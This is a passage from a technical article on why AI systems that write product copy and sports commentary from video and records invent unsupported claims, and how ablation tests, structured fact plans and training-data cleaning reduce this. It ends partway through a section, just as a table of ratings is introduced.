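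The researchers prepared 5,063 cases, each with a multiple-choice question and three versions of a video. One version had no added claim, one showed an accurate claim on the screen, and one showed the same claim with one fact changed, such as "four people" to "three people". The false fact was always among the possible answers. Across 11 models, mean accuracy was 90.1% without a claim, 98.5% with an accurate one and 51.9% with a misleading one.

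The misleading text almost certainly caused the errors. Of the answers that were correct without a claim, 42.8% switched to the wrong answer that the text supported, and only 0.6% switched to any other wrong answer. Blurred or badly chosen frames would have spread the errors more widely among the wrong answers.

Better visual perception didn't prevent the models from switching away from correct answers. Seed 2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash were about equally accurate without a claim, but Seed switched 47% of its correct answers, compared with 27% for Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 23%. Size made little difference either. Five Qwen3.5 models with between 9 and 397 billion parameters all switched between 44% and 48% of their correct answers.

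Models accepted 72% of the false claims about whether something happened or succeeded, and 65% of those about comparisons. They accepted 27% of the false claims about visible properties such as colour, and only 8% of those about the subject of the whole video. This is a problem for advertising, where on-screen text is more likely to announce a result or a comparison than to name a colour.

In a sample of their written reasoning, the models cited the on-screen claim as evidence for 75% to 100% of the switched answers. They sometimes noted that the picture contradicted the claim, but in 86% of those cases they explained the conflict away. Zhu and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside a model.

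The researchers also built a system that shows why removing the text is a better test than warning the model about it. A model looks for conflicting evidence in the video in one pass and decides what to hide in another. It then answers the question from the edited video without seeing the earlier discussion. This raised three commercial models' accuracy with misleading claims from 47–64% to 82–85%, while asking the models to review their own answers added at most six points. Without the hiding step, Qwen3.5-Plus's accuracy was only 52%.

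The effect may be weaker in free descriptions, because nobody offers the model the false fact as a possible answer. INFACT also found a milder effect, but its text was less misleading. About four fifths of the subtitles that Yang and colleagues added to the videos were irrelevant, and the rest were false. On questions about what the video shows, Gemini 3 Flash kept 91% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 kept 82% and the open models kept between 56% and 72%. Subtitles with spelling errors and bad timing did much less damage. The irrelevant and false subtitles were more harmful than blur or visual noise for most of the open models, but slightly less harmful for Gemini 3 Flash.

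Sound can mislead a model in a similar way. Huang and colleagues describe tests in which a model given the sound of thunder reports lightning that the video doesn't show. Instructions can also mislead a model. If the shop's brief calls the kettle "quick-boiling", the phrase may well appear in the draft.

The shop can test for this by masking the on-screen text, muting the sound and deleting any product claims from the brief, one at a time. Masking all the text permanently would be a mistake, because correct text made the models more accurate than they were with the picture alone.

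### Briefs that ask for more than the source holds

The source for the Tarn kettle filled only 37 of the 200 words requested. The same limit applies to claims. If a text makes $n$ different checkable claims and the source supports only $K$, the number of unsupported claims $u$ must satisfy

$$u \geq n - K.$$

The record for the steel-coloured kettle supports three claims, and the clip adds about four by showing someone fill the kettle, set it down, switch it on and pour. If a brief leads the model to make 12 different claims, at least five will have no support. The model can avoid this only by repeating itself, adding opinions or writing less than the brief requires.

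The arithmetic is certain, but how models behave under such pressure is less clear. Rawal and colleagues found only a weak link between caption length and hallucination cost in ARGUS, which seems to count against this explanation. However, the human captions were about twice as long as the models', so the models still had plenty left to describe, whereas a model given the kettle brief would run out of material.

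The ARGUS cost score also reflects the share of faulty sentences rather than their number, so even if long captions had the same score as short ones, an editor would have more errors to correct in the long ones.

Asking for detail can have the same effect as asking for length. Like the camera field in Khedia and colleagues' timelines, an instruction to "mention the material, the boiling time and how easy it is to clean" forces the model to claim something, even if the record has no fields for those details.

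It is harder to judge whether asking for persuasive text leads a system to make things up. AI Realtor wrote listings that people preferred to those of estate agents and still got the recorded facts mostly right, so persuasive text can be largely accurate. But it worked from fairly full property records. A model that has to excite the reader about a kettle, given only three facts, has few ways to do so without inventing details, and training that rewards persuasion could make it invent more.

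To test whether the brief is causing the errors, the shop can ask the same model for 40, 80 and 160 words from the same source and count the unsupported claims in each draft. If the short drafts have none and the errors begin once the supported facts run out, the brief requires more text than the source can support. The shop can also keep the longer limit and add ten checked facts to the record. If the new facts then replace the invented claims, the model had been filling space. If even the 40-word draft includes an unsupported claim, such as a three-minute boil time, the cause lies elsewhere.

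### Testing a faulty draft

Models generate text partly at random, so comparing one draft from before a change with one from after it proves very little. The shop should generate perhaps 20 drafts under each condition and count how many contain the claim. If "boils in under three minutes" appears in 14 of 20 normal drafts and in 13 of 20 when every frame is black, the clip can't be the source. If the count falls to 2 after the shop removes two sample advertisements from the prompt, those advertisements are the main cause.

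A blank video is the best first test because it separates what the model gets from the picture from what it gets elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues gave 14 models only the text of their questions, accuracy was between 26% and 31%, compared with up to 78% with the video. They had already removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, but advertising briefs aren't filtered this way. If the model only describes a black screen, a clip of an empty worktop can be used instead.

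More than one cause may be at work, so a claim that becomes rarer without disappearing calls for another test.

| Test | What to change | If the false claim disappears or changes | If it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank video | Make every frame black, but keep the record and the brief | Something in the clip led to the claim, so test the frames, their order and the on-screen text | The claim comes from the record, the brief, the sample texts or the model's training |
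| More frames | Sample more densely, or swap in a frame that shows the event | The evidence hadn't reached the model | The model misread or ignored the evidence, or the clip doesn't contain it |
| Reordered clips | Swap or shuffle the shots | The model takes the order of events from the video | The model relies on the order in which such events usually happen |
| Removed text | Mask on-screen text and subtitles, and delete product claims from the brief | Words in the input supplied the claim | The picture, the training or the length of the brief is a likelier cause |
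| Shorter output | Ask for no more than the source can support | The brief asked for more than the source holds | Length isn't the main cause, so check the sample texts and the evidence |

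## Supplying structured facts to the writing model

When a writing model fills a gap in the evidence with a false claim, the obvious remedy is to change its input. In structured conditioning, the model writes from explicit, selected facts or events instead of raw video or a loose prompt. The shop can then check a short list of facts before the model writes any prose, which is easier than finding errors in finished copy.

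The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract facts from the record and events from the clip.
2. Validate them, either by rule or against a second source.
3. Select the ones the text should mention.
4. Arrange them in a content plan, which lists the facts for each sentence in order.
5. Write the text from the plan and nothing else.

The extracted facts can be free text or fixed fields. Free text can describe anything, but a simple program can't detect its errors. For example, the note "someone fills a steel kettle" may state a material when the video showed only a colour. Fixed fields (action: fill; object: kettle; colour: steel) let a program check that each value is of a permitted kind, and so reject "steel" as a colour. However, they leave out whatever the designer didn't foresee. If the list of actions has no entry for boiling over, the extractor will either miss that event or put it in the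 wrong category.

One model can do all five steps in a single response. This saves a second model call, but the clip and its on-screen text stay in the input while the model writes, so "Boils in 60 seconds!" can still end up in the copy. A second model that receives only the plan does not have that text in its input. Zhu and colleagues' results with misleading on-screen text support this separation, because hiding the text worked much better than asking a model to review its answer. However, the second model cannot detect when the plan contradicts the clip.

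### Deciding what happened in a match

Sports commentary is a good test of the procedure because a match consists largely of events that can be recorded as structured data. *An LLM-Based Automatic Sportscast Solution for Robot Soccer Matches* (Petri, Brienza and colleagues, July 2026) describes an automatic commentator for RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. The system uses fixed rules to identify what happened and a language model only to put it into words.

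One neural network finds the robots and the ball in the video, and another identifies each robot's team by its jersey colour. Text recognition reads the score on the screen. The software converts positions in the picture into positions on the pitch to measure the ball's speed and distance.

The ball has to move far enough and fast enough to count as an event. This filters out tiny movements and most cases in which a referee repositions the ball. The software then compares the ball's direction $\hat{u}$ with the directions of a teammate and of the opponent's goal:

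$$c_{\text{team}} = \hat{u} \cdot \hat{u}_{\text{team}} \qquad c_{\text{goal}} = \hat{u} \cdot \hat{u}_{\text{goal}}$$

Each value is the cosine of the angle between two directions, and equals 1 when they are the same. If the ball moves closely enough in the direction of a teammate, the software labels the event a pass. To count as a shot, the ball must move toward the goal, travel a minimum distance forward and not head too directly toward a teammate. The software reports a goal only when the score on the screen goes up.

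The result is an event tuple, a short record with the action, the team and a confidence value. Before calling the language model, the software discards duplicates, unimportant events and outdated positions or scores, and puts goals ahead of shots and passes. The prompt contains checked fields such as the action, the team and the current score, which the model must turn into one short, factual sentence without adding other people or actions. In quiet spells, the software uses a separate prompt to generate a sentence about the general state of play, based on the score, recent possession and recent events.

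Petri and colleagues call the narration "hallucination-free" but give no error rate for it. When they compared the comments with the play by hand, they found occasional false events, for example when the tracker mistook something else for the ball. In three clips, the average error in the robots' positions was between 0.64 and 0.93 metres on a pitch of 14 by 9 metres. This is only weak evidence of how accurately the system located the ball, and the event rules depend mainly on the ball's position.

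A small tracking error can change which event the writing model receives. Suppose the rules require a cosine of at least 0.95, and the ball rolls two metres straight towards the goal, with a teammate 25 degrees to one side. Then $c_{\text{goal}}$ is 1 and $c_{\text{team}}$ is 0.91, so the event is a shot. If the tracker puts the end of the ball's path 0.6 metres too far towards the teammate, the measured direction turns by about 17 degrees. This raises $c_{\text{team}}$ to 0.99, and the model receives "pass" instead of "shot".

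The rule for goals is safer because it uses a second source, the scoreboard. *SoccerNarrate* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system without such a rule. Its video-language model processes a match at two frames per second and writes a few words of commentary each second, without an event list. In 45 matches, it confused shots and goals 110 times. A scoreboard check would catch most of the false goals among these errors if the software read the score correctly.

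To score SoccerNarrate, a language model looked for mentions of 14 types of event in each 30-second stretch of commentary. A mention counted as correct if an event of the same type occurred in that stretch or within 15 seconds of it. Of the mentions, 48.8% were correct, and they covered 61.3% of the events. Human commentators had a precision of only 48.0% on the same test because they often anticipate events or return to them later, so the 48.8% is not the share of true statements. About 78% of the unmatched mentions were close to a real event but named the wrong type, and 18% had no event nearby.

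Structured records need to be checked too. Jin, Qin and colleagues (April 2026) presented GAMESIGHT, a system that adds names and statistics to soccer commentary, in *Towards Automatic Soccer Commentary Generation with Knowledge-Enhanced Visual Reasoning*. While preparing their data, they found that 133 of 471 matches in a widely used dataset had goals missing from both the event labels and the commentary. A writing model that copied the original labels perfectly would have given the wrong score in many of those matches. The researchers added 188 goals from another statistics site.

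### Getting the player's name right

A system can supply the player's name before the model writes, or leave a gap and fill it afterwards. *NBA_Streaming* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark for live basketball commentary, takes the first approach. Its system waits until an event seems to have ended, then follows the ball to predict the event type, the player and the detailed action, such as a "driving floating two-pointer". It passes these predictions to Qwen3-VL-8B as text, together with visual features.

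The researchers had the same model describe the same events, adding the predictions one at a time. This comparison gives some of the clearest evidence that structured facts help.

| What the writing model received | Event type correct | Action correct | Player names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of the scene | 13.5% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| + event prediction | 69.9% | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| + player prediction | 72.0% | 40.7% | 28.6% |
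| + action prediction | 71.4% | 47.1% | 28.5% |

The names were almost never right until the system supplied them, and even then more than 70% were wrong. These figures include only events whose start and end the system had placed to within two seconds, which it did in 59% of its responses.

In one example, C. Coward missed a shot, caught the rebound himself and scored. The system got the sequence of actions right but credited the miss to K. George, the rebound to M. Williams and the basket to C. Gillespie.

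The module that recognises players uses no outside knowledge, so it apparently doesn't use the team line-ups. The dataset contains 539 players, but only ten are on the court at once. Limiting the choice to the current line-up would exclude many impossible names, although the module could still confuse two people who are both playing.

In GAMESIGHT, an existing soccer model writes a sentence with a placeholder instead of the player's name. A second video-language model then chooses the player from the current line-up, which the software updates after each substitution. This second model also receives the goals and cards so far, the latest commentary, and any faces or shirt numbers that the software recognised in close-ups.

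This second model named the right player in 71.1% of 2,305 test passages. It had scored 35.9% before Jin and colleagues trained it for the task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.6% without such training. Three professional commentators who did the same task on five matches were right 96.3% of the time. Each test passage was about a single player, so a sentence in which one player passes to another would probably be harder.

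With a placeholder, the name is chosen separately, so an editor can review it without rereading the whole commentary. The software can also use a less specific description, such as "a Burnley player", when the evidence for a name is weak. GAMESIGHT identified the right team in 84.7% of the passages, so this would avoid some of the wrong names. When the correct team was already known, its accuracy for players rose to 75.9%.

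SoccerNarrate uses team rosters only to correct names in the transcripts it is trained on. This reduced the share of wrong names from 28.4% to 0.1%, but the model can't learn from corrected transcripts who is on screen in a new match. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that its commentary still contains wrong names, and suggest also using rosters when the model writes commentary.

| System | What the writing model receives | Who chooses the name | Names correct |
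|---|---|---|---|
| Petri and colleagues | Checked action, team and score | Nobody, as the event names only the team | Not applicable |
| Jin and colleagues | Video for the first draft; draft, line-up and match history for the revision | A second model, after the first draft | 71.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Predicted event, player and action, with visual features | A recognition module, before writing | 28.5% |
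| Jia and colleagues | Video and the commentary so far | The writing model itself | Not measured |

The two accuracy figures don't show that filling in names afterwards is better. The soccer model worked on selected passages about one player, whereas the basketball system had to find the events itself in a continuous broadcast and often name several players.

### Plans for records and product copy

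Extracting facts from a record mostly means reading its fields, so the main work is deciding what to say and in what order. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) split this work between two models in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*. They used tables about people, paired with descriptions that often contained facts missing from the tables.

A planning model first writes a sequence of field names, with a marker at each sentence break. For the steel-coloured kettle, the plan could be "colour, capacity | power". The planner may use only field names that occur in the table, and a program then inserts the values, so the plan can't contain an invented number. A second model turns the plan into sentences.

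Three annotators marked every hallucinated word in 100 texts from each version of the system. The share of hallucinated words was 20.9% when BART, an older language model, wrote directly from the table, and 15.3% when it wrote from a plan. The plan alone didn't eliminate hallucination because the model had learned from descriptions containing information that wasn't in their tables.

Liu and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the training input. If a description mentioned something that wasn't in the table, such as a cemetery, they added it to the plan for that training example. The writing model learned to use only names that appeared in the plan. After training, it received only plans made from the table, and the share of hallucinated words fell to 8.1%. These rates are old, but the comparison suggests that a team training its own writing model needs plans that match the training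 texts.

The average text also shrank from 81.6 tokens to 39.7. If the sampled error rates apply to texts of average length, hallucinated words fell from about 17 per text to 3, while other words fell from about 65 to 36. The shorter texts still mentioned 99.7% of the table's entries, slightly more than before, so they seem to have lost phrasing and elaboration rather than recorded facts.

The way a plan groups facts can cause an error even when every value in it is correct. One table described a Norwegian politician who belonged to a party, Nasjonal Samling, and was a "member of" Hirden, its paramilitary wing. When the plan put these facts in separate sentences, the model's text was correct. When it put them in the same sentence, the model called both organisations parties.

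A plan for names and dates can also fail to prevent smaller additions. Liu and colleagues present another text from their best system as free of hallucinations, but it says that a politician graduated from the "law department" of Union University, when the table gives only the university.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Stick to Facts*, use a looser form of guidance for product descriptions. Their Fidelity-oriented Product Description Generator receives keywords such as "high-waist", "jeans", "blue" and "ZARA", each with a label for its type, such as colour or brand. Before choosing each word, the model estimates which type should come next and looks up the keywords of that type. In simplified form, the information it retrieves is

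$$o = \sum_k \pi_k \sum_i v_i^k$$

where $v_i^k$ is the numerical representation of the $i$-th keyword of type $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the weight on that type. If nearly all the weight is on "brand", then $o$ consists almost entirely of information about Zara. This makes "Zara" more likely and "Uniqlo" less likely, but the model still chooses from its whole vocabulary.

Three people rated 100 descriptions for fidelity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.38 for this system and 1.91 for an earlier type of model that could copy words from its input. Both predate today's large language models, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

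The system's example shows why matching keywords isn't enough. The keywords for a Prada bag include nylon and backpack, but not a zip or a solid colour. The generated description adds both, and Chan and colleagues treat it as faithful. The human-written reference also mentions them, so they may be true of the bag, but under the shop's rules they are unsupported additions. On average, the system had ten keywords for descriptions of 63 words, which left plenty of room for such details. A plan can avoid this by limiting the number of sentences as well as supplying the facts.

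### Tracking objects in a video

Most videos have no scoreboard or line-up, but specialist vision models can supply some structure. *GLaVE-Cap* describes a system in which one model finds the objects in selected frames and another outlines and follows them. The system draws the outlines on the frames and numbers each object. If a detected object overlaps little with anything already tracked, it gets a new number. In the kettle clip, the kettle could be object 1 throughout and the mug object 2.

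A video-language model then writes two notes for each selected frame, one on what has changed since the previous selected frame and one on details such as colour and position. Both notes refer to objects by number, which makes it easier to merge them without confusing similar objects. The model also receives an overview of the whole video as context for each moment.

To test the captions, GPT-4o answered questions about each video using only its caption, and could reply that the caption didn't mention the answer. When it did answer, it was wrong 16.0% of the time with this system's captions and 17.9% to 21.7% of the time with captions from five other methods, all using GPT-4o as the captioning model. The improvement in coverage was larger, as this system's captions lacked the answer to 19.4% of the questions, compared with 32% to 53% for the others. However, this system probably had an advantage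 in coverage because the questions came from captions it had written, and people checked them afterwards.

The numbered outlines helped most with counting and position. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 51.3% on an existing counting test, and from 48.1% to 53.1% on questions about spatial relations in the researchers' own benchmark. But the overall share of wrong answers barely changed, at 15.9% without the outlines and 16.0% with them. A shop whose captions often report two mugs instead of one has a good reason to add tracking, but tracking won't help if the main problem is invented boiling times.

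Specialist models can also introduce errors. If the tracker loses the mug during a camera cut and gives it a new number, the next model may report a second mug.

### The kettle advertisement from a plan

The shop can now replace its first draft, which described the kettle as stainless steel and gave a boiling time of under three minutes. The extractor takes the capacity, power and colour from the record, and four actions from the clip: filling the kettle, setting it on the worktop, switching it on and pouring. An employee confirms that the colour matches the picture and that the actions are in the right order. Boiling time has no entry because neither the record nor the clip gives it.

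The shop leaves out the worktop, which wouldn't interest a buyer, and arranges the rest in a plan:

| Sentence | Content allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour: steel; capacity: 1.7 litres; power: 2,200 watts; one word of praise | Record, except for the praise |
| 2 | Actions, in order: fill at the tap, switch on, pour | Clip |
| 3 | An invitation that makes no claim about the product | None needed |

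A model that follows the plan might write:

> This handsome steel-coloured kettle holds 1.7 litres and runs at 2,200 watts. You fill it at the tap, press the switch and pour.

Under the shop's rules, four of the seven claims in the first draft were errors. The source supports all four claims in the new draft. Passing the field name with its value matters here, because "colour: steel" leads to "steel-coloured", while "steel" alone could easily be written up as a material again.

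The new draft is also less persuasive, since a fast boil is a better reason to buy a kettle than its wattage. The shop can restore that selling point by timing the kettle. If a litre of water at 20 °C takes 2 minutes 55 seconds to boil, the shop can add that time to the record, and the copy can include "boils a litre in under three minutes". This is close to the claim in the first draft, but a measurement now supports it.

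### When the extractor is wrong

Supplying structured facts moves much of the risk of error from the writing model to the extractor. If the extractor is right about 90% of events and the writing model copies them perfectly, one event in ten in the finished text is still wrong.

If the writer also makes mistakes, independently of the extractor, the share of correct statements is roughly

$$P(\text{correct}) = a \times w,$$

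where $a$ is the extractor's accuracy and $w$ is the share of facts that the writer reports correctly. With $a = 0.90$ and $w = 0.98$, about 88% of the statements are correct. A perfect writer would raise this only to 90%, whereas an extractor with 95% accuracy would raise it to 93%. A team in this position should spend its money on the extractor.

Accuracy for complete events can also be lower than 90%. If the system extracts the action, the player and the time separately, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, it gets all three right in only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of events, so about 27% of sentences that state all three would contain an error.

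Validation can remove some of these errors. Let $r$ be the share of wrong events that a check rejects and $f$ the share of correct events that it rejects by mistake. The error rate among the remaining events is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-r)}{(1-a)(1-r) + a(1-f)}.$$

With $a = 0.90$, $r = 0.60$ and $f = 0.05$, the error rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Out of 100 extracted events, the check removes six wrong ones but also between four and five that really happened. This is a good tradeoff for an advertisement, but a match report would be useless if the check removed the winning goal.

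The remaining errors may be harder to spot. A model describing a blurry clip directly might write that a player "appears to" pass the ball, but an event field that just says "pass" omits that uncertainty. The robot soccer system calculates a confidence value for each event, but Petri and colleagues don't list it among the fields in the prompt. Including it would be safer, because the writing model could then use cautious wording or leave the event out. This helps only if the values are realistic, so that events with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time.

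Comparing the finished text with the plan won't reveal an extraction error, because the two match, so somebody has to compare the plan with the video. A person can do that in a minute or two for a 24-second clip, but for a season of television the shop's method would need a lot of staff or a second, independent extractor.

### Coverage and style

A system that writes only from fields will omit anything it has no field for. If a robot falls over during a match, the commentary can mention it only if somebody has written a rule for falls. Selection rules can also remove important events. When two events of similar priority occur close together, the robot soccer system keeps the earlier one. Shots and passes have the same priority, so if a shot immediately follows a pass, the system could report the pass and omit the shot.

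Strict plans also produce plain prose, and audiences often want more than a list of events. Jin and colleagues found that 15% of live television soccer commentary contained background knowledge, such as statistics or the state of the match, compared with 3% of written live commentary. GAMESIGHT adds such material in its final step. People rated its commentary 4.08 on average, compared with 3.14 for human-written live text and 4.22 for television commentary.

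Structured facts can also supply statistics that make commentary more interesting. GAMESIGHT uses GPT-4o to think of relevant questions, and a program looks up the answers in a database that excludes later matches. References to goals in the current match were 98.8% accurate, and references to other details, such as fouls and corners, were 90.7% accurate. But the lookup answered only 81.8% of 500 test questions correctly, so these statistics need their own validation.

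SoccerNarrate has no database, and its output sometimes includes a player's season record that nothing in its input supports. A system without reliable statistics would do better to leave them out and make the text lively through rhythm, word choice and opinion. Similarly, the shop can let the writing model word the closing invitation freely, as long as the invitation contains no claims about what the kettle can do.

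## Cleaning and labelling the training examples

A checked plan controls which facts a writing model receives, but a model trained on old catalogue texts may still add claims like the ones in them. A shop that trains its own model can fix the training pairs. Suppose one pair matches the record for the steel-coloured kettle, which gives only capacity, power and colour, with the catalogue text "A steel kettle holds 1.7 litres and boils in three minutes." The record doesn't support the boiling time, and the shop can deal with this in five ways.

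| Option | What happens to the pair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the example | The record and the text both leave the training set | Correct details go too |
| Rewrite the text | The text becomes "A steel kettle holds 1.7 litres" | Clumsy or incomplete sentences |
| Enrich the source | The record gains "boiling time: three minutes" | An unchecked claim stays in the record |
| Label the example | A tag before the record marks the text as partly unsupported | Even the "cleanest" group may contain errors |
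| Label single words | A program marks "boils in three minutes" | The labels may be wrong, and the model needs extra parts |

Most of the experiments with these methods date from 2020 to 2022 and used models far weaker than today's. Their error rates are out of date, but the comparisons still show each method's drawbacks.

### Filtering by suspect phrases

*DeepGen* (Golobokov, Chai and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that Microsoft used for search advertisements on Bing. The model that wrote the ads had been trained on millions of texts written by advertisers, each paired with text from the web page it linked to. It learned popular claims such as "Free Shipping" and "15% Discount" and added them to ads for pages that didn't mention them.

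The team studied the errors that human judges had found, compiled a list of risky phrases, and added checks for brand names and web addresses. A program applied these rules to the training texts before training and could apply them again to the finished advertisements.

Judges found content that the linked page did not support in 8.9% of the advertisements from the model trained on unfiltered texts, and in 4.4% of those from the model trained on filtered texts. Text quality did not fall. Filtering the output as well lowered the unsupported share to 3.0%, though this further drop is within the margin of error. The output filter also rejected about 15% of the advertisements, which the system replaced with texts from other models or phrases copied from the page.

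The advertisers' own texts scored only 92.7%. Some of their unsupported claims were probably true, since an advertiser knows whether delivery is free even if the page doesn't mention it. A model trained on these texts learns to make such claims whether or not they are true.

A phrase list can catch only the claims someone thought to include, so a list built around delivery and discounts would miss "dishwasher safe".

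### What a filter removes by mistake

Suppose the shop has 1,000 training pairs, and 300 of the texts say something that their records don't support. A filter finds 80% of these 300 and wrongly removes 10% of the 700 clean pairs. That leaves 60 divergent pairs and 630 clean ones, so the share of divergent pairs is now

$$\frac{60}{60 + 630} \approx 8.7\%,$$

down from 30%. The filter has removed 310 pairs, of which 70, or 23%, were clean.

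On a dataset like WikiBio, where about 62% of the reference texts diverge, the same filter would remove more than half of the pairs, and 27% of the remaining texts would still diverge.

The average also doesn't show which examples the filter removed. Suppose 20 of the 700 clean texts give a boiling time that is in their records, and a filter that rejects every mention of boiling times removes all 20. Losing less than 3% of the clean texts would barely change an overall score, but the model would have no example of how to use that field and might leave out a boiling time that the shop had measured. To catch this, the shop should count how many clean texts mention each field before and after filtering. It should also compare a suspect phrase with the record before deleting the pair.

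The remaining divergent pairs may also have something in common. If all 60 contain "loved by families" and the filter has no rule for that phrase, filtering makes this error of the shop's more common, raising its share of the training texts from 6% to 8.7%.

A team can delete more of its training examples without hurting the results if the model has already been pretrained. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, trained a small network from scratch on the cleanest fifth of WikiBio. Its PARENT precision barely improved, from 75.9 to 76.3, while its recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. By contrast, Liu and colleagues, whose work on content plans appeared in the last section, got good results from only 5% of their data. They used BART, which had been pretrained on general text.

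One study ranked about 250,000 training examples by how many names, dates and similar details in the text were missing from the table, relative to the text's length. BART produced 1.8 of these unsupported details per 100 tokens after training on the cleanest 5% of examples, compared with 9.4 after training on a random 5%. It still mentioned 98.9% of the table entries, but this fell to 90.3% with only the cleanest 1%. The same program selected the examples and counted the errors, so the result doesn't show whether other kinds of invention became rarer. Teams that fine-tune a current model can probably discard more training examples than teams that train a model from scratch.

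### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

A filter can also use the loss, the penalty a model receives during training. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, studied models that write headlines from news articles. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text, such as the word "Thursday". The headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of examples with a loss above 40 contained added facts.

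Loss truncation uses this difference in three steps:

1. Train the model on all the examples for a while, because at the start of training the losses don't yet mean much.
2. Estimate the loss above which a chosen share of recent examples falls.
3. Continue training, but ignore every example above that limit.

For headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set the share at 60%, so the model eventually ignores the 60 of every 100 that fall above the limit. If only 35 of every 100 contained added facts, at least 25 of those 60 were fully supported. Ignoring them does less harm because the model first trains on all the examples and has already learned some wording from them.

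Readers gave the resulting headlines an average factuality rating of 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinarily trained model with a standard search for likely wording. The 3.79 also depended on a selection step, in which the system generated many headlines and chose at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. This step reduced the diversity score from 0.88 with loss truncation alone to 0.12. Ordinary training with unrestricted sampling scored 0.98. The factuality ratings don't include loss truncation alone, so they don't show how much it contributed.

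Loss truncation has a weakness that matters for advertising, because a high loss marks a text as unusual rather than unsupported. In the earlier example, 40% of the texts added a nationality, and in 10% of those it was "Canadian". The loss at that point is $-\ln(0.4 \times 0.1) \approx 3.2$ for "Canadian" but only $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.5$ for a text without a nationality, so loss truncation would rightly target the "Canadian" text.

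Suppose 90% of the shop's catalogue texts call a kettle "quick to boil", with nothing in the records to support it. For a model that has learned this frequency, the loss is about 0.1 for using the phrase and 2.3 for leaving it out. Loss truncation would tend to drop the texts without the phrase and keep the unsupported ones. It therefore works better on scattered errors than on unsupported claims repeated across many texts.

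### Rewriting the text or enriching the source

Rewriting a reference text keeps the good part of it. The crudest way to rewrite is to cut off the end, where Liu and colleagues had noticed more unsupported details. Their reference texts averaged just over four sentences. When they kept only the first sentence, the unsupported details in BART's output fell from 9.9 to 4.3 per 100 tokens, but its coverage of the table fell from 98% to 75%. Keeping two sentences gave 6.7 unsupported details per 100 tokens and 90% coverage. A shop that did this would lose any correct facts that its copywriters usually put last, such as the warranty.

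Deleting only the unsupported phrases is more precise, but what remains may not be a sentence. The people who cleaned ToTTo's references could repair the grammar, but a program that only deletes words can't. Risky details can also be replaced with placeholders. Murakami and colleagues describe a slogan generator whose training texts contained markers such as "person" instead of names. After generation, a program looked up the real name and inserted it. This works for names and numbers that come from a data field, but not for an invented feature.

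Enriching the source adds the missing information to the input and leaves the text unchanged. As the last section described, adding unmatched names to the training plans greatly reduced invented details. The method also worked with very little data, which makes it attractive for a shop with a small catalogue. When BART was trained on only 100 examples, enriched plans reduced unsupported details from 4.3 to 0.8 per 100 tokens, while coverage stayed at about 79%.

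A fact added to the input doesn't have to be true to be useful in training. If the input contains "boiling time: three minutes" and the text repeats it, the model learns to take boiling times from the input. But the shop must keep this training copy separate from its real product records. Otherwise a copywriter's old guess could become an official specification and pass every later check against those records.

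### A tag for each example

Filtering discards whole examples, but a model can also learn from a doubtful text if the text is labelled as doubtful. Filippova put a tag, called a control code, in front of each source to show how much of the paired text the source did not support. When generating new text, the model always received the tag for the cleanest texts.

To choose the tags, she needed a score for each pair. One score is the share of different words in the text that don't occur in the source:

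$$h = 1 - \frac{|W_{\text{text}} \cap W_{\text{source}}|}{|W_{\text{text}}|}$$

"A steel kettle holds 1.7 litres" scores 0.50 because three of its six words are missing from the record, which contains only "steel", "1.7" and "litres". Adding "and boils in three minutes" raises the score to 0.73 because none of those words are in the record. The record fully supports the first sentence, but harmless words such as "a" and "holds" still count against it. This matters less than it seems because the method uses the scores only to rank the texts and divide them into five groups, each with its own tag.

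The other score allows for paraphrase by comparing two models. One takes only the text as input, and the other also takes the source. If a table lists a writer's profession but not her nationality, the model with the table predicts "writer" after "is a". If the next word is actually "French", the model without the table may give it a higher probability than the model with the table does. The score counts the words that get a higher probability from the model without the source and that the model with the source did not predict, then divides by the length of the text.

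Human raters judged 200 WikiBio examples and found 51% of the sentences faithful without tags, 76% with tags based on shared words, and 66% with tags based on the two models. Fluency improved slightly with both kinds of tags. Sentences mentioned an average of 4.5 table entries without tags and with the two-model tags, and 4.3 with the shared-word tags.

The tags are easy to add because they don't change the model's design. But they only rank examples against others in the same catalogue, so the cleanest fifth of a very poor catalogue may still be poor. A single tag also can't show which part of a text is wrong.

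### A label for each word

*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) labels individual words instead. One example sentence describes Kian Emadi as a British track cyclist born on 29 July 1992. The source table supports "track cyclist" but gives neither his nationality nor his birth date, so deleting the whole sentence would also remove the correct part.

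Their program gives each noun, adjective and number a score. A word in the table gets the full score, and a word that often occurs in texts with the same table entry gets part of it. The program then averages the scores within each phrase, so that "29", "July" and "1992" receive the same label. If the average is low, it labels the words in that phrase as unsupported. The researchers compared these labels with human ones and found that 81% of the words the program had marked were unsupported, but that it had missed 40% of the unsupported words.

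The labels control a decoder (the part of the model that writes the text) with three parallel branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. At each word, the model combines their internal states:

$$d = w_c d_c + w_h d_h + w_f d_f$$

During training, the fluency weight $w_f$ is always 0.5. For a supported word, the content weight $w_c$ is also 0.5 and the hallucination weight $w_h$ is zero. For an unsupported word, $w_c$ is zero and $w_h$ is 0.5. Much of what the model learns from unsupported words therefore ends up in the hallucination branch, which the user can turn down when generating text. For generation, the researchers chose $w_c = 0.4$, $w_h = 0.1$ and $w_f = 0.5$. Setting $w_h$ to zero made the texts slightly more precise, but they covered less of the table.

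The table below shows human ratings for WikiBio from the two studies. The studies used different raters and counted fluent sentences differently, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

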